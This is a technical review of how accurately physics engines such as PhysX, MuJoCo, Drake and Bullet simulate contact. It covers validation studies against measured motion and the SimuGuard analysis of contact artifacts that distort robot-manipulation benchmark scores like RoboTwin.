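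Error control also makes it possible to model how friction makes an object at rest harder to move than one already sliding. The convex fixed-step methods allow only one friction coefficient for both cases. CENIC allows two, and in a simulation of a box on an oscillating conveyor belt, the box alternately stuck and slipped. The moment when the box stuck again was clearly visible only at a very tight tolerance.

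CENIC has practical limits. The user still has to choose a tolerance, and a thin object can still pass through another if the tolerance is too loose for its size. The simulation slows down whenever collisions become complicated, which makes it harder to use in a program that must keep pace with a real robot. Kurtz and Castro ran it on a single processor thread, while much robot learning depends on thousands of simulations running in parallel on graphics processors.

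A tighter tolerance only brings the simulation closer to the exact solution of its own contact model. If the stiffness, the friction or the shape of the spoon is wrong, CENIC will compute the wrong motion at any tolerance. In the dish-rack test, the simulated objects behaved much like the real ones but did not follow the same paths. Kurtz and Castro attribute this to the sensitivity of the model and the chaotic motion of tumbling objects, which the replay did not correct. That is plausible, but a single replay cannot separate those effects from an error in the contact model.

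## Physics engines compared with measured motion

When a simulated replay of a long manipulation task goes wrong, there are too many possible causes to isolate one. To test how accurately an engine computes contact, researchers use simpler scenes with one or a few objects, a known starting state and no policy. The best of these studies also record how the real objects moved, which the earliest ones did not.

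### Comparisons without a physical reference

Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015), in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, built the same four scenes in Bullet, MuJoCo, ODE, PhysX and the game engine Havok. The scenes were a robot hand gripping a capsule, a humanoid falling and thrashing on the floor, a chain of five links swinging freely, and 27 capsules dropping in a heap. They left Havok out of the gripping test because its joint controller did not work. For each engine, they measured how much the results at longer time steps differed from that engine's own result at a step of 1/64 ms.

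They concluded that each engine did best on the kind of scene it was built for. MuJoCo was the fastest on the three robot-like scenes and the slowest on the falling capsules, where ODE computed about 23,700 steps per second and MuJoCo about 3,600. The game engines' advantage was only in speed, since MuJoCo deviated least from its reference even with the capsules.

This method detects only numerical error, and Erez and colleagues deliberately excluded errors in the contact model. In their grasping test, every engine held the capsule when the time step was short enough, so the wide differences in the longest workable time step were also numerical. The engine versions are now more than a decade old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

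Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, calculated how many times a cube should roll over on its way down slopes of 0 to 30 degrees, then tuned Bullet, MuJoCo, ODE and DART to match. The best match needed a friction coefficient of 1.0 in Bullet and DART, 2.0 in ODE and 3.0 in MuJoCo. These numbers are rough, because Chung and Pollard tried only those three values and the theory assumed only that the cube doesn't slip. A more troubling result is that MuJoCo, which gave the best overall match on the slopes, did poorly with the same settings in a second, more complex scene.

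*Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) used a real robot arm and motion capture to test simulators, and found that they reproduced the arm's own movement well but were much less accurate at simulating contact between objects. Later work has therefore concentrated on the objects.

### One cube, three friction coefficients

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulated toss from the recorded position and velocity, then scored it by combining the squared errors in position and rotation, averaged over the recording. They used an optimizer to search for the friction, stiffness and damping that gave each engine the lowest average score.

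| Engine | Mean position error, share of cube width | Mean rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The average position errors were between 1.4 and 2.5 cm, which is good for an uncontrolled, tumbling object, but errors varied widely between tosses. The rotation errors had standard deviations of 20 degrees or more, mainly because the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce. MuJoCo produced more, but with softer impacts and deeper overlap between the cube and the table, and no single setting fixed this across all the tosses. On some tosses, often those in which the cube struck the table with an edge or a corner, all three engines were inaccurate.

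The friction column matters most for anyone setting up a benchmark. The cube and table were the same throughout, and a tilt test had put their friction coefficient at 0.18. None of the engines did best with that value, and Bullet's best value was 3.6 times Drake's. (The journal version of the paper misprinted Bullet's parameters, and the friction column shows the corrected value.) The error in every engine was sensitive to friction, so the differences are not just noise in the fit. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each contact model may need its own coefficient to make up for effects it leaves out.

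A fitted coefficient is therefore partly a property of the engine. Under Coulomb's law, an object sliding at speed $v$ on a level surface stops after a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$. At 1 metre per second, that is 51 cm with Drake's coefficient, 14 cm with Bullet's and 28 cm with the measured one. Copying Bullet's value into Drake would shorten the slide by almost three quarters. Drake's own value suits tosses but would presumably let a pushed cube slide too far.

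The same difficulty appears in newer work on robot manipulation. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted object parameters in MuJoCo so that a simulated robot, given commands recorded from a real one, moved objects the same way. When they moved the scenes to PhysX, they had to adjust contact and damping settings for that engine before it reproduced three of the recorded tasks.

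Acosta and colleagues tested only one other system, the two-legged robot Cassie, as it landed from 22 jumps. In simulation, they applied the recorded motor torques without feedback and scored the 50 ms around each landing. They excluded Bullet because it could not model the inertia of Cassie's motors and gearboxes. This time MuJoCo had the lower error, 30.0 against 38.0 for Drake on a weighted score without physical units. The difference cannot be attributed to the contact solvers alone, because the robot models also differed: Drake could not represent the closed linkages in Cassie's legs. Both engines closely reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis. They were less accurate when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, where the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. Both engines treated each contact as a point, which cannot resist twisting as a patch of rubber does.

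The friction coefficients fitted for Cassie were close, 0.45 in Drake and 0.43 in MuJoCo. However, the robot's feet hardly slipped in the recordings, so other values would have fitted almost as well, and the close match is not evidence that friction coefficients carry over between engines.

### Three current simulators on fourteen scenes

In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) went beyond a cube and a jumping robot, recording about 1,560 motion-capture trials in 22 families of tasks with rigid objects, rope, cloth and foam. They measured friction on an inclined plane, bounce on an air-bearing rail, and the stiffness of the cloth and foam with material tests. They rebuilt 14 of the tasks in Isaac Sim, Newton and Genesis, a newer simulator with its own rigid-body solver. They gave each simulator the measured parameters and left its other settings at their defaults. For rigid objects,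 Isaac Sim used PhysX and Newton used a MuJoCo solver.

Real objects do not repeat their motion exactly, so the useful comparison is with the spread of the real trials. If $E$ is the root-mean-square distance between two trajectories, $g_i$ is real trial $i$ of $n$ and $\bar g$ is their mean, the normalized error is

$$\frac{E(g_{\text{sim}},\,\bar g)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} E(g_i,\,\bar g)}$$

A value of 1 means the simulation was as far from the average real trial as a typical real trial was. The trajectory is the object's position for rigid objects, the curvature at tracked markers for cloth, and the areas of small triangles between markers for foam.

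| Scene | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic tetrahedron sliding off a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plastic wedge dropped into a groove | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin, stretched | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin, sagging | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
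| Satin, flung | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam, stretched | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam, sheared | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
| Soft foam, twisted | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Soft foam, bent | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

The other two scenes were a pendulum and a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls.

Isaac Sim's largest errors were on flung cloth, where they ranged across six fabrics from 62 to 128 times the real spread. Genesis's largest ratio was 51, for stretching Oxford fabric. It also gave the pendulum a period about 2.5 times too long and produced no usable run of the cradle. Newton's largest ratio was 56, for bending hard foam, where Isaac Sim's was 58. Newton and Isaac Sim had nearly equal errors on every foam test, although they use different methods for soft bodies. This suggests that part of the error came from something the two set-ups shared, such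 as the measured stiffness or the way the foam was held.

The sliding results are less clear than they appear in the main table. On the slope, Newton had by far the largest error with the metal cube but the smallest with a wooden or plastic cube. The turntable ranking also changed with rotation speed. At one speed, Newton's error with the metal cube was 2.0 and Isaac Sim's was 5.7, while at the other two speeds Newton's errors ranged from 9.5 to 36 across materials. A claim such as "PhysX is better at friction" would need to include at least the material and the speed.

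Newton consistently did poorly in the tests where the real trials varied least, presumably because friction held the cube nearly still. On the slope, its errors in these tests were 6 to 25 times the spread of the real trials, while the other two simulators' errors stayed below a tenth of the spread. The creep in MuJoCo's soft friction may be the reason. But if the lengths are in millimetres, as the tracking system suggests, the wooden cube was typically off by about 15 mm within 0.3 seconds, which seems a lot for creep alone. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause.

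That case also shows why a normalized error should be reported with the spread of the real trials. The wooden cube's ratio was 25 because its real trials hardly varied. The metal cube in the main table had a ratio of only 1.95 in Newton, despite an error of about 74 mm, because its real trials were scattered. The ratio is a good test of whether a simulation could pass for another real trial, but a poor guide to whether an object ended up close enough to its target.

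The cradle results cast doubt on the measured parameters themselves. On the real toy, the last ball left with 93 percent of the first ball's speed. The figure was about 19 percent in Isaac Sim and 24 percent in Newton, close to the 20 percent that would result if all five balls stuck together. The scene description that Wang and colleagues wrote for a parallel test of video-generating models gives the balls a coefficient of restitution of 0.20, meaning that two balls separate at a fifth of the speed at which they met. In a chain of four separate collisions, each collision passes on a share $(1+e)/2$ of the speed, where $e$ is this coefficient, so reaching 93 percent requires an $e$ of about 0.96. If the engines also used 0.20, much of the error came from that value and would have occurred even with a perfect solver.

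No simulator came close to the measured motion of the bouncing ball or of sagging or flung satin, and all three simulated soft foam poorly. Even with the reservations above, a benchmark score that depends on any of these deserves more suspicion than one that depends on a block sliding down a ramp.

### Default or tuned settings

Wang and colleagues used default settings to test how the simulators perform without tuning. This also prevents a team from improving its favourite engine by fitting it to the test data. However, default settings do not make the comparison fair, because developers choose them for speed and stability as well as accuracy, and make different choices. *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (2019) lists default friction coefficients of 0.5 for some engines and 0.71 for others. GAUGE avoided that problem by supplying measured friction,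 but the cube tosses show that one measured value can suit one engine much better than another. Results also depend on the time step. GAUGE simulated rigid objects in steps of 5.6 ms, about eight times as long as those in the cube study.

Tuning can remove a good part of the error with little data. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, pushed one cube into another and fitted MuJoCo's friction and contact settings to three recorded collisions. On 14 collisions not used in the fit, the average error fell from 1.14 to 0.73 on a score that combines position and rotation, so more than a third of the original error came from the settings. The new collisions used the same cubes on the same table, though. Chung and Pollard's second scene gives reason for caution about other motions, because a fitted value can hide an error in the contact model that reappears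 when the motion changes.

A tuned comparison shows how accurate each engine can be, and it is fairer to the engines if the researchers tune them all with the same effort and test them on scenes not used for tuning. Acosta and colleagues left Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator, out of their comparison because users could not adjust its contact compliance at the time, and it reproduced the cube tosses poorly without that adjustment. A published benchmark may have run with settings that are neither the defaults nor a good fit, so the most informative test for someone reading its scores would replay measured motion under the benchmark's exact settings.

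### From a wrong trajectory to a failed task

Nothing in these tests reacts to the error. In a closed-loop run, if a simulated cube slides 2 cm too far, the policy can reach 2 cm further. The error then adds a little time and may not change the outcome. Erez and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of four engines in which a walking controller was so robust that the choice of engine made little difference. They add that one can't generally expect such robustness.

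Feedback can't correct every error, because the attempt may be over before the policy can respond. This can happen if the cube falls off the table, or if the simulator throws a can out of its basket, as in the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced. How much an error matters also depends on the task. An error of a few millimetres can jam a peg in a hole, but RoboTwin allows 3 cm when placing an object on a stand, so an error of 1.4 cm matters there only if the object was already near the limit.

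Trajectory errors can't be converted into an expected change in success rate, let alone a change in how policies rank. An engine that makes every object slide too far may lower all policies' scores by similar amounts, or it may lower only the scores of policies that push objects rather than lift them.

The scenes also leave out sustained grasping. Most manipulation depends on a gripper holding something for several seconds, whereas tosses, landings, slides and bounces involve brief contact or an object moving on its own. Erez and colleagues simulated a grasp but had no real one to compare it with. *Let's Push Things Forward* (Stüber, Zito and Stolkin, 2019) describes one study that came closer, in which Kolbert and colleagues compared MuJoCo with measurements of a real robot shifting objects within its grip. MuJoCo's predictions were useful but not highly accurate. Its soft contacts limited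 accuracy, especially when contacts were rigid or changed between sticking and slipping.

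## Changing one engine setting inside a benchmark

A laboratory replay can show that an engine moves a cube wrongly, but not whether the error would have lowered a policy's score. To find out, researchers need to run a benchmark episode twice with the same robot commands but one difference in the physics. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard to do this and reported results from five benchmarks in October 2026. Most of their work concerns RoboTwin 2.0 and two policies. LingBot-VA is a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions, and HyVLA is a vision-language-action model.

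### Recording and replaying an episode

SimuGuard attaches to the function that advances the engine by one time step. Before each step, it stores the commands to the robot's joints. After the step, it stores the position and velocity of every body, and it stores every contact along with the impulse and overlap that the engine reports for it. The policy and the benchmark's evaluation script run unchanged. Recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each step in RoboTwin, but it didn't alter any of the 59 object paths that Zhou and colleagues compared with and without it.

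A replay has to match the recording exactly, because otherwise a changed outcome might come from the replay itself. PhysX keeps internal data about existing contacts that users cannot save, so a simulation restarted in the middle of a contact drifts by millimetres or centimetres. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded commands from the first step. It also has to restore values that lie outside the physics. RoboTwin's success checks use the gripper opening that the policy commanded, and without that value the replay reproduced only 7 of 12 recorded outcomes. LIBERO's code rewrites the solver's starting guess before each step, and when SimuGuard left this out, none of 33 replays matched. With both fixes, the replays of 96 failed RoboTwin episodes and 400 LIBERO episodes matched the recordings bit for bit.

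The researchers could then change one setting and see whether the recorded commands led to a different outcome. Changing it from the first step also affects how the robot grasps the object, and this turned failures into successes even in episodes where nothing odd had happened. In most tests they therefore switched to the new setting 0.1 seconds before the suspicious contact, so that everything up to the switch stayed the same.

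### Detecting a contact artifact

Zhou and colleagues define a contact artifact as motion that starts at a contact and isn't explained by the robot or gravity. SimuGuard checks for these artifacts in three stages.

The first stage picks out sudden motion. The object must have touched another body within the last 40 ms, must be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and must have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one 4 ms step, an acceleration of about nine times gravity. It must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms, and either fly freely for 16 ms or keep colliding violently with its container.

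A bottle dropped into a bin can meet all these conditions, so the second stage compares the object's peak speed with the speed it would reach in free fall, $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the height it has dropped. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the peak speed is more than 1.5 times the free-fall speed, which is about 2 m/s after a 20 cm drop. On a RoboTwin task that involves dropping bottles into a bin, this stage discarded all 20 events that the first stage had found.

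The third stage deals with pushes that the robot passes on through another body, such as when it shoves a basket and the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard discards the event unless the object moved at least 1.5 times as fast as any body that touched both it and the robot just beforehand.

To check the results, five robotics engineers watched 60 short clips of the can-in-basket task without knowing which ones SimuGuard had flagged. They judged the motion physically implausible in 37 of the 40 flagged clips and in none of the other 20, which showed fast but ordinary motion. The detector is therefore reliable on this task, though it did much worse on two other benchmarks.

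### Thin-walled containers and the scripted expert

On RoboTwin, the artifacts were concentrated in five container tasks, in which the robot places an object in a basket or stacks bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 episodes on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, 12 of its 146 failures contained one. HyVLA showed the same pattern, with artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the container tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six other tasks.

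An artifact doesn't always cause a failure. Artifacts also occurred in 19 of LingBot-VA's successes on the container tasks, mostly on the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket.

RoboTwin's scripted expert had the same problem. Sixteen of its 22 failed attempts on the can task contained an artifact, and 13 of those 16 succeeded when Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies. The expert knows exactly where every object is, so poor perception cannot explain these failures.

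RoboTwin skips seeds on which the expert fails, so the engine also affects which starting states are scored. In one comparison with 20 scored episodes per task, RoboTwin skipped 18 seeds on the three-bowl task with the released engine and 11 with a repaired one. Skipping these seeds may raise the policies' scores slightly if scenes that go wrong for the expert are also more likely to go wrong for the policy. The effect is probably small, because the artifacts are haphazard. LingBot-VA ran the can task three times, and on 15 of the 37 seeds it succeeded in one run and failed in another.

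Engine errors also matter more as policies improve, because the policy itself causes fewer of the remaining failures. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) classes RoboTwin 2.0 as saturated, meaning that the best policy is expected to succeed at least half the time on at least 90 percent of the tasks. With so few failures left to separate the leading policies, an engine error that once made little difference can determine which one ranks first.

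### From a rejected triangle to a thrown can

The false overlaps come from the threshold described earlier, below which RoboTwin's version of PhysX, 5.3.1, discards a triangle when it measures the distance between two shapes. The triangles are successive guesses in GJK, a standard algorithm for finding the closest points of two convex pieces. A triangle with almost no area has no reliable direction, so the program replaces it with one of its edges. It does this whenever

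$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

where $ab$ and $ac$ are two edges of the triangle in metres. The number on the right, about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, is the relative precision of the computer's single-precision arithmetic. It doesn't adapt to the size of the shapes. For a right triangle with two equal legs of length $\ell$, the left side is $\ell^4$, so PhysX rejects any such triangle with legs shorter than about 18.6 mm. PhysX 5.4.0 uses $2^{-46}$, which lowers the limit to about 0.35 mm.

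After rejecting the triangle, the search can stop early and return points that are not the closest. The next stage of the program may then choose a face on the wrong side of the wall, reverse the direction of the contact, and report the gap plus the thickness of the wall as an overlap. In one episode, a piece of the can was 21 mm from a piece of the basket when PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one step while the robot was not touching it.

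The evidence for this diagnosis is strong. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions, and it reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. When they changed only the threshold, the false contacts disappeared and four genuine ones kept their depth. They then changed only this threshold in a copy of RoboTwin's engine and ran the scripted expert on 60 seeds per task. Attempts with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on the three-bowl task. Updating the simulator might not have helped, because releases 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 of SAPIEN, the package RoboTwin uses, still contained PhysX 5.3.1.

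A false overlap would do less harm if the engine removed it slowly. The entry "Overlapping objects explode" in NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* recommends limiting the separation speed. The stress test described earlier, which compared PhysX, MuJoCo and Bullet without a robot, supports that advice, since PhysX didn't throw the can at all under the strictest limit.

With RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed in that test was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. In MuJoCo, the median speed stayed below about 1.5 m/s at every depth. But the two bodies were actually overlapping at the start of the stress test, so it shows how each engine responds to an overlap. It does not measure how often MuJoCo or Bullet would report a false overlap in RoboTwin's scenes.

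General advice on settings can mislead here. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* suggests a larger contact offset and more position iterations if collisions look wrong for objects whose collision shape PhysX stores as a grid of distances. RoboTwin's can and basket consist of convex pieces instead. For them, a smaller offset removed most of the artifacts, and more iterations made the can leave faster.

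The smaller threshold only prevents false overlaps. Zhou and colleagues also ran 13 difficult contact scenes without a robot, including one in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX the two cubes really overlapped, by up to 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s with either threshold. MuJoCo produced no such error in any of the 13 scenes.

### New episodes in the repaired engine

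A policy running in the repaired engine can respond to what happens, so the result is a proper benchmark score. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA on 20 new episodes of each container task in both engines.

| Task | Successes, released engine | Successes, repaired engine |
|---|---|---|
| Place can in basket | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack three bowls | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Place object in basket | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
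| Place bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All five | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

Twelve of the episodes in the released engine contained an artifact, and none in the repaired engine did. The nine-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors, but the sets of seeds that passed the expert's screening differed slightly between the two engines. Of the 83 seeds scored in both engines, eight succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one. An exact test on those ten seeds gives a p-value of 0.11, which would not be convincing on its own.

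The larger sample for HyVLA provides stronger evidence. HyVLA succeeded in 269 of 300 episodes in the released engine and 290 of 300 in the repaired one, a seven-point rise of about 3.4 standard errors. The number of episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the repair and 721 without it, so the repair did not make the whole benchmark easier.

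Changing the mass of one object, a single number in its file, had an even larger effect. RoboTwin's can weighs 10 g. When Zhou and colleagues made it 100 g, LingBot-VA's success rate on the can task rose 21 points, from 74.4 to 95.6 percent (67 to 86 of 90 episodes). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 to 33 points. Both masses are plausible, since an empty aluminium can weighs a little over 10 g and one with some drink left in it could weigh 100 g. The camera images look the same with either mass.

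Why the heavier can helped is less clear. In the stress test, PhysX threw it almost as often as the light one, though only about half as far. A heavier can may also behave differently in the gripper. Raising the number of solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed in the stress test, yet LingBot-VA's success rate with that change was 86.7 percent, an increase within sampling error. A benchmark score alone can't separate these effects.

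Reruns of the recorded episodes come closer to doing so, because they change the setting only just before the artifact. LingBot-VA had 21 failures with an artifact on the can task. When rerun, the same commands succeeded in 19 of these with a contact offset of 1 mm, in 18 with the separation speed limited to 1 m/s, in 14 with the heavier can and in 12 with more solver iterations. The two changes that act most directly on the false contact or the speed of its removal worked best, as expected from the diagnosis.

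Chance also plays a part in these failures. In another test, the researchers replayed each of the 21 episodes up to one second before the artifact, then let LingBot-VA choose new actions with the physics unchanged. It succeeded in 10. The policy samples its actions at random, and a slightly different movement often avoided the false contact.

### Four ways to score the affected episodes

Developers who cannot repair a benchmark's engine still have to decide how to score episodes with an artifact. On the container tasks, 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 episodes had one. Its success rate would be 75.8 percent if all 59 counted as failures and 98.5 percent if all counted as successes. For HyVLA, with ten such episodes out of 100, the range is 86 to 96 percent. Zhou and colleagues compare four scores within or near these ranges, each based on a different assumption.

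| Score | What it assumes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | The policy is to blame for every ejection | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replayed | The policy would have acted the same way without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Excluded | Episodes with an artifact are as hard as the others | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Closed loop with a speed limit | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |
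| New episodes in the repaired engine, for comparison | The repair removes the false contacts and does no harm | 98.0% | 96.7% |

For the replayed score, they repeated the recorded commands and limited the separation speed of the ejected object to 1 m/s, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. This turned 21 of LingBot-VA's failures into successes and 10 of its successes into failures, so the score is

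$$\frac{216 + 21 - 10}{260} = 87.3\%$$

The same brief limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact, which suggests that it has few side effects.

The replayed score measures how much the ejection mattered given the recorded commands. It is a weaker estimate of what the policy would have scored, because the robot cannot react when the object ends up somewhere else. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 episodes in the repaired engine, and 34 of the 40 failures with an artifact became successes. But the new threshold also affects ordinary contacts during a grasp, so the motion drifted away from the recording, and 27 of the 197 successes without an artifact became failures. After all the changes, 217 episodes succeeded, or 83.5 percent, but LingBot-VA scores 98 percent in the same engine when it can respond to what it sees.

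Zhou and colleagues prefer the replayed score because replaying keeps the recorded actions and alters the physics of one object for only 0.3 seconds. But exclusion was more accurate in their results, giving scores within about a point of the repaired engine's for both policies, while the replayed score was about 11 points too low for LingBot-VA and 6 for HyVLA. Exclusion may work less well elsewhere. It discards more than a fifth of LingBot-VA's episodes here, and it would overstate a policy's ability if the artifacts occurred mostly in difficult scenes.

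The speed limit worked badly when left on for the whole episode, even though NVIDIA recommends such a limit. LingBot-VA's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent on the same seeds, and HyVLA's fell about as far. This may be because the limit applies to every contact, including those between the fingers and the object. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the limit changes the task.

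HyVLA comes first on the reported and replayed scores, and LingBot-VA on the other two, but these data don't show that either policy is better at the container tasks in either engine. HyVLA's reported lead of about seven points is partly due to the mix of episodes, because the can task, on which LingBot-VA did worst, made up 90 of LingBot-VA's 260 episodes but only 20 of HyVLA's 100. Giving each task equal weight raises LingBot-VA's score to 85.6 percent. In the later run with 20 episodes per task, LingBot-VA scored 89 in the released engine and HyVLA scored 90. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA leads by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.7.

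All these scores also depend on RoboTwin's own success checks, which SimuGuard does not change. When Song and colleagues rescored LingBot-VA with repaired checks, its success rate on RoboTwin fell from 93.1 to 90.0 percent. Zhou and colleagues ran all 50 tasks separately, and the policy's success rate rose from 90.8 to 93.0 percent when they excluded episodes with an artifact. The two corrections are similar in size but opposite in direction, and neither team applied both to the same episodes.

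### Five models and a real robot

Zhou and colleagues also report that the repair brings the simulated ranking much closer to the ranking on a real robot. They ran five models on the container tasks in both engines, with 20 episodes per task. For the real trials, they trained each model further on 100 real demonstrations of each of three tasks (stacking bowls, stacking blocks and placing objects in a basket), then tested it ten times per task on a two-armed robot. The simulated and real rankings therefore come from separately trained versions of the models, on tasks that only partly match.

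| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

The Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings is 0.40 with the released engine and 0.97 with the repaired one. Most of this improvement comes from HyVLA's drop from first place to fourth.

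With a larger sample, HyVLA moves from fourth place to third in the repaired engine. It succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes, which brings its total to 290 of 300, or 96.7 percent. This puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to 0.87. In the released engine, HyVLA succeeded in 89.7 percent of the larger sample, so it stays first and the correlation stays at 0.40. But if LingBot-VA had succeeded in one more of its 100 episodes there, it would have overtaken HyVLA, and the correlation would have been 0.70.

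The top four models are too close together to rank with these samples. In the repaired engine they are within about three points of each other, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2.6 points. On the real robot, the gap between 24 and 20 successes is 13 points, with a standard error of about 11. Only StarVLA is clearly different, and it comes last in both engines and on the robot. A simulator that always put StarVLA last and ordered the other four at random would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.5 with the robot's ranking, and the correlation would be 0.9 or higher one time in six.

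The change looks smaller when measured by MMRV, which takes the margins into account. With the larger HyVLA sample, MMRV falls from 0.08 in the released engine to 0.02 in the repaired one. Both values are low because most of the misordered models performed about equally well on the robot.

The repair still plausibly improves the ranking, since the artifacts lowered some policies' scores more than others', but five models with 30 real trials each are too few to establish this. The artifacts also don't undermine every comparison on RoboTwin. For its clean setting, Jiang and colleagues list a best reported score of 95.8 percent and 72.8 percent for X-VLA. Artifacts changed LingBot-VA's score by about two points over the full benchmark, and a shift of that size would not reorder two policies 23 points apart.

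### Benchmarks where the correction hardly mattered

Outside RoboTwin, correcting for artifacts changed most scores by about a point or less. The corrected rate in the table below excludes episodes with genuine artifacts. For RoboLab and the eight models on RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues estimated the share of these episodes from a human review.

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes | Reported | Corrected |
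|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | PhysX | π0.5-DROID | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | PhysX | GR00T N1.7-DROID | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | InternW0, the best of eight models | 360 | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |
| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The exception is XR-1 on RoboDojo, where seven of 40 episodes contained an artifact and all seven failed. The sample is small and comes from only four tasks. Among the eight models with published results on a real robot, the correction on RoboDojo did not reverse the ranking of any pair, and the Spearman correlation with the real success rates stayed at 0.81.

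An artifact lowers a score only if the policy would otherwise have succeeded, and most of these policies fail most of the time. Of the 416 RoboDojo episodes that SimuGuard flagged, only ten were successes. But excluding flagged episodes is a weak test for policies that fail so often, because it barely changes a low success rate. If a tenth of the episodes contain an artifact and all of those fail, excluding them raises a success rate of 40 percent to 44, but a rate of 2 percent only to 2.2. If each flagged episode could have been either a success or a failure, X-VLA's rate on RoboDojo could lie between 15.8 and 31.6 percent, and another model, OpenWAM, could lie between 18.9 and 40.9. Most of the flags were false alarms, so the true uncertainty is much smaller. A run in a repaired engine would still be better evidence that artifacts don't change the ranking, but nobody has yet repaired RoboDojo's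 engine.

The detector is seriously limited by its false alarms. On RoboLab it flagged 20.7 percent of one policy's episodes and 11.2 percent of the other's. One of the researchers watched 100 flagged and 100 unflagged episodes from each of RoboLab and RoboDojo. After weighting for the different kinds of event, they estimate that 26 percent of the flags on RoboLab and 30 percent on RoboDojo were correct. Many false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack that slides on the table. Only one of the 200 unflagged episodes contained an artifact, so the detector missed little.

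On RoboLab, a much simpler rule, which flags an episode if any object exceeds a certain speed, did about as well as SimuGuard. The speed rule scored 41 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of artifacts found, and SimuGuard scored 39. However, the speed rule's threshold was chosen to give the best score on the reviewed episodes, while SimuGuard's thresholds were fixed in advance. When both methods flagged the same number of episodes, SimuGuard found 84 percent of the artifacts and the speed rule found 65 percent. Zhou and colleagues treat the flags as a shortlist for a person to check, which seems the right use. Counting every flag as an artifact would overstate the number of artifacts by a factor of three or four.

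The genuine artifacts on RoboDojo include false contacts like RoboTwin's, but these have a different cause. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, where the threshold that causes RoboTwin's false contacts has no effect. In one episode, a test tube shot out of its rack at 2.6 m/s. When Zhou and colleagues restarted the simulation one step earlier with PhysX on a CPU, the false contact did not appear and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. They have not yet found the cause.

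RoboLab has another fault, in which objects stick to the fingers of an open gripper. A separate rule flagged this in 179 of the 4,800 episodes. The researchers checked 20 clips, and in half of them the object was stuck to the gripper or passing through it. Leaving out all 179 episodes raises π0.5-DROID's success rate from 28.1 to 29.2 percent, a larger change than the correction for ejections makes.

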